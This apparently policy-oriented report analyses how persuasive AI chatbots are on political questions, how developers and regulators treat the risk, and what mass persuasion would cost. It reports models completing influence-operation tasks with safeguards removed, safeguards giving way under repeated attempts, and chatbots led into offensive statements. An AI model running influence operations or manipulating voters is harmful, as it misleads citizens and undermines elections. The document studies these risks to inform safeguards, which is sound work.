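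The chatbots were also about twice as persuasive when they argued for the liberal side, with effects of 16.9 to 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.9 to 11.9 for the conservative side. Each chatbot opposed the participant's own view, so the two sides were heard by different people, and conservatives on Prolific may have been easier to persuade on these issues. Even so, a benchmark that tested only one side would misrepresent a model's average effect.

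To find out what the persuasive conversations had in common, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of them from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Each additional point for urging the user to act outside the chat, for example by calling a state representative, was associated with 0.38 points more movement on the five-point attitude scale. Each additional point for rebutting the user's position was associated with 0.33 points less movement, and citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. These correlations don't show that the strategies caused the differences, because a model may suggest calling a representative once the user is persuaded, and may rebut more when the user resists.

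The models almost never refused, so a developer can't count on refusals to prevent open persuasion on ordinary political questions. In one conversation in November, Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for its assigned position.

The benchmark's finding that frontier models outperform campaign advertisements is good evidence about acceptance, but it is of little help in deciding whether a campaign should buy conversations instead of advertisements, because the researchers paid people to take part and measured their opinions immediately after the conversation.

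### How developers and official bodies treat the risk

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred people from using its models to build applications for campaigning and lobbying, saying it didn't yet know how effective personalized persuasion would be. It also tested models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its process for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track and what safeguards they require. It stopped these tests in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

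OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk also has to be plausible, measurable, "net new," and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could have produced the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Cheap dialogue arguably meets that condition, since no campaign in 2021 could hold a million tailored conversations at five cents each. But a few thousand changed votes, however much they matter, don't count as severe harm under a definition limited to death, grave injury and economic damage.

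OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the company might be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI (2026) returned to persuasion in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. OpenAI has set risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and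 argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

Google does have a manipulation threshold, although it too calls it exploratory. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers how widely it will release the model and what rival models can already do. Cost isn't part of the manipulation threshold, but it is part of Google's threshold for automating AI research, which a model reaches only if it can replace a research team at a roughly comparable price. A manipulation threshold could include a similar condition, such as matching a skilled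 canvasser at a small fraction of the cost.

*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models for misuse before the US midterms. Given 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, they scored 94 and 90 percent. Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run such an operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but without them Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. These tests measure whether a model will help a propagandist and how much staff time it could save, but not whether anyone would believe what it produces.

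The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies with the most advanced models to meet their legal obligations, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers who follow the code must always assess harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They must estimate its likelihood and severity, then reduce the risk until it is acceptable. A developer could include cost and reach in those estimates.

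The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence, comes closest to separating acceptance from exposure. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report finds that AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence that it manipulates people at scale. The report also finds that many tools for making synthetic content are "free or low-cost," as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

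| Document | Treatment of persuasion | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | No longer tracked | In the general "net new" criterion | In the same criterion |
| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | Systemic risk without tiers | Not for manipulation | Scale of harm |
| Frontier Safety Framework, Google | Exploratory threshold | Not for manipulation | Size of the release |
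| Election safeguards, Anthropic | Usage rules, misuse tests and monitoring | No | Not measured |
| EU code of practice | Mandatory assessment for those who follow it | Could affect likelihood | Could affect likelihood and severity |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Review of evidence | Price of content tools | Little evidence of manipulation at scale |

None of the company documents includes an estimate of what it costs to persuade someone.

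### Two scenarios with the same budget

An assessment that covers the whole process can multiply the quantities together. If a persuader spends B dollars at a cost of c per conversation, then

people persuaded = (B/c) × E × t × s × h.

Here c includes the costs of inference and recruitment, and depends on the opt-in rate. E is the survey effect compared with what the listener would otherwise have heard, t is the transfer rate, s is persistence, and h is the share of the gain that remains after rivals make their own case.

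The next table applies this to two persuaders who each spend $100,000. One is a campaign that texts voters. The other is a company that argues for a position when users of its own chatbot ask about politics. Both examples are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Input | Low scenario: texting campaign | High scenario: chatbot owner | High result relative to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cost per conversation | 12 cents | 12 cents | – |
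| Recruitment cost per conversation | $7 (7 cents per text, 1% opt in) | None | – |
| Total cost per conversation | $7.12 | 12 cents | 59 times |
| Effect compared with the alternative | 3 pp | 12 pp | 4 times |
| Transfer rate | 25% | 50% | 2 times |
| Persistence | 15% | 60% | 4 times |
| Share of the gain left by rivals | 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| People persuaded | 8 | 30,000 | 3,800 times |
| Cost per persuaded person | $12,700 | $3.33 | – |

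The campaign's price per text comes from Wisconsin, and its opt-in rate lies between the two counts there. Its 3-point effect is about how much more dialogue persuaded people than a short written message did in the *Levers* study. This assumes that the voters would otherwise have read a good written message. The campaign talks to them in spring, so most of the effect fades by November, and an opponent cancels half of what is left. The company's users would otherwise have received no persuasion, so its effect is close to that of the least persuasive model in the November benchmark. The company talks to them about a month before the vote, and no one counters its persuasion.

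Recruitment accounts for a factor of 59 in the gap between the scenarios, and the other four inputs together account for a factor of 64. If computing were free, the campaign could hold less than 2 percent more conversations. Computing is the company's only cost, so each fall in its price lets it do more persuasion until it runs out of users with political questions. The choice of model, which made a difference of a factor of about 1.6 in the November benchmark, matters far less than whether the persuader already has an audience.

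The transfer rates are guesses, and the company's rate may be far too high. If covert persuasion in ordinary use has about a twentieth of the effect of an open conversation, as in Kalla's experiment, the high total falls from 30,000 to about 3,000. That may be too low, since the company's users raise the subject themselves.

Persuaders could also spend their money on video advertising. At 5 cents a showing, $100,000 buys two million showings. Suppose the video has an immediate survey effect of 13 pp, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, and only 1 percent of that effect carries over to ordinary life. With the low scenario's fading and rivals, the video would still persuade about 195 people. The texting campaign would persuade about 32, even if its listeners would otherwise have heard nothing and the effect were 12 pp. In the high scenario, the video would persuade about 22,000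 people at the experts' median transfer rate of 14 percent, compared with the company's 30,000. At the 1 percent rate, it would persuade only about 1,600.

A developer can measure only some of these inputs before it releases a model. It can compare the model's persuasive effect with that of a written argument making the same points, using several sets of instructions and having the model argue both sides. It can also survey participants again weeks later. But it can't know what a campaign will pay for each text message or how many voters will answer. These gaps support OpenAI's case for monitoring after release, but monitoring can't replace the tests, because a count of conversations doesn't measure how many minds they changed. A company that runs a popular chatbot has the best data on exposure, since it can count how often people ask the chatbot about candidates and policies.

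### Safeguards for each quantity

Some rules limit whom a persuader can approach. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need a person's consent to use such a voice, so a campaign can't make up for a low opt-in rate by having an AI phone everyone on its list. The ruling doesn't cover typed conversations. For texts, US mobile carriers require organizations that send in bulk from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register. Registration helps carriers trace and block abusive senders, but it has little effect on the price of each text, and a covert operator can use social media or a messaging app instead.

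In July 2026, NPR reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota had to disclose in the first message when a virtual assistant was conducting the conversation. A similar requirement for AI-generated election information was pending in New Jersey. Based on the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, such rules will probably not make the AI less persuasive to people who reply. Disclosure lets voters decide whether to talk to a machine, but it may not tell them who is behind it. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who receives up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even if an AI had good information, the question of who was behind it would remain.

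Developers can also refuse campaigns as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for the midterms, which Tech Policy Press found notably similar, but OpenAI restricts the scale of campaigning while Anthropic restricts deception. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a person reviews each one, or to run a campaign chatbot for the public. An assistant like the one that texted voters in Wisconsin would break these rules. Campaigns may still use the products for research, planning and speeches that a person will deliver. Anthropic bans deceptive campaigns, fake content and misleading claims about voting, but it treats writing campaign material as a legitimate request.

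A ban by one supplier doesn't raise the price of a conversation much, because a campaign can switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model for about a cent a conversation, though it may lose some persuasiveness. OpenAI's ban on political advertising inside ChatGPT could matter more, because it stops campaigns from buying access to people already talking to a chatbot. The ban was still in force in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

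Neither ban would stop a chatbot's owner from favoring one side. Both companies test their models for political bias. Anthropic checks whether its models give opposing views equal depth, and reported scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. It has published its test questions and method, so outsiders can repeat the check. They would have to keep repeating it during an election, because a company can change its standing instructions to a model overnight.

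Cheap computing weakens safeguards that work most of the time, because it makes repeated attempts affordable. If a model responds appropriately to 94 percent of attempts to enlist it in an influence operation, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails at least once in ten attempts is 46 percent. If it responds appropriately to 90 percent, that chance is 65 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single failure may be of little use, but the calculation shows why developers also need to watch for repeated attempts and ban the accounts responsible.

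In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so requiring accuracy would reduce the harm of each conversation more than its persuasive effect. The 14,000 conversations in the low scenario would contain more than half a million claims, at about 37 per conversation, which is too many for people to check one by one. A campaign could restrict its assistant to approved material, as Convos does, and regulators could check a random sample of transcripts. Restricting the material doesn't rule out every failure, however. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells organizing tools to progressive campaigns, told NPR that users can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

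No safeguard directly changes how long persuasion lasts. But because its effects fade, monitoring and transcript checks are most useful in the last week before a vote, when there is also the least time to correct a false claim.

### Objections to restricting AI persuasion

Persuading voters is a normal part of politics, and the US Constitution protects political speech especially strongly. A law that banned AI from arguing for a candidate would restrict what a campaign may say and how it may say it, even when every claim is true. Chen and colleagues call persuasion a legitimate and central part of democratic debate, and see the danger in foreign interference, manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. Disclosure and consent rules are easier to defend than a ban because they don't restrict the argument itself. If a few private companies supply the best models, those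 companies' usage policies can determine which campaigns get to use them, even though the policies aren't laws.

Restrictions also deprive voters of some conversations they would value. Tom Carroll of Convos told NPR that its assistant answers within 30 seconds in any language, which few local campaigns could offer with volunteers. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells similar software, said the aim was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter." Both are selling a product, but someone who wants to know a council candidate's position on policing may have nobody else to ask. Jessica Alter, chair of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that AI can save a channel people already hate. She thinks campaigns should use AI to find new ways of reaching them.

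OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. The limits apply to everyone, so a volunteer group with no staff and a national party both lose their public chatbots, but the party can more easily pay people to have the conversations instead. Anthropic's approach would let the volunteer group keep its chatbot as long as the chatbot was honest. But it would also let a rich campaign make a truthful, one-sided case to millions of people individually, much as McKenna fears.
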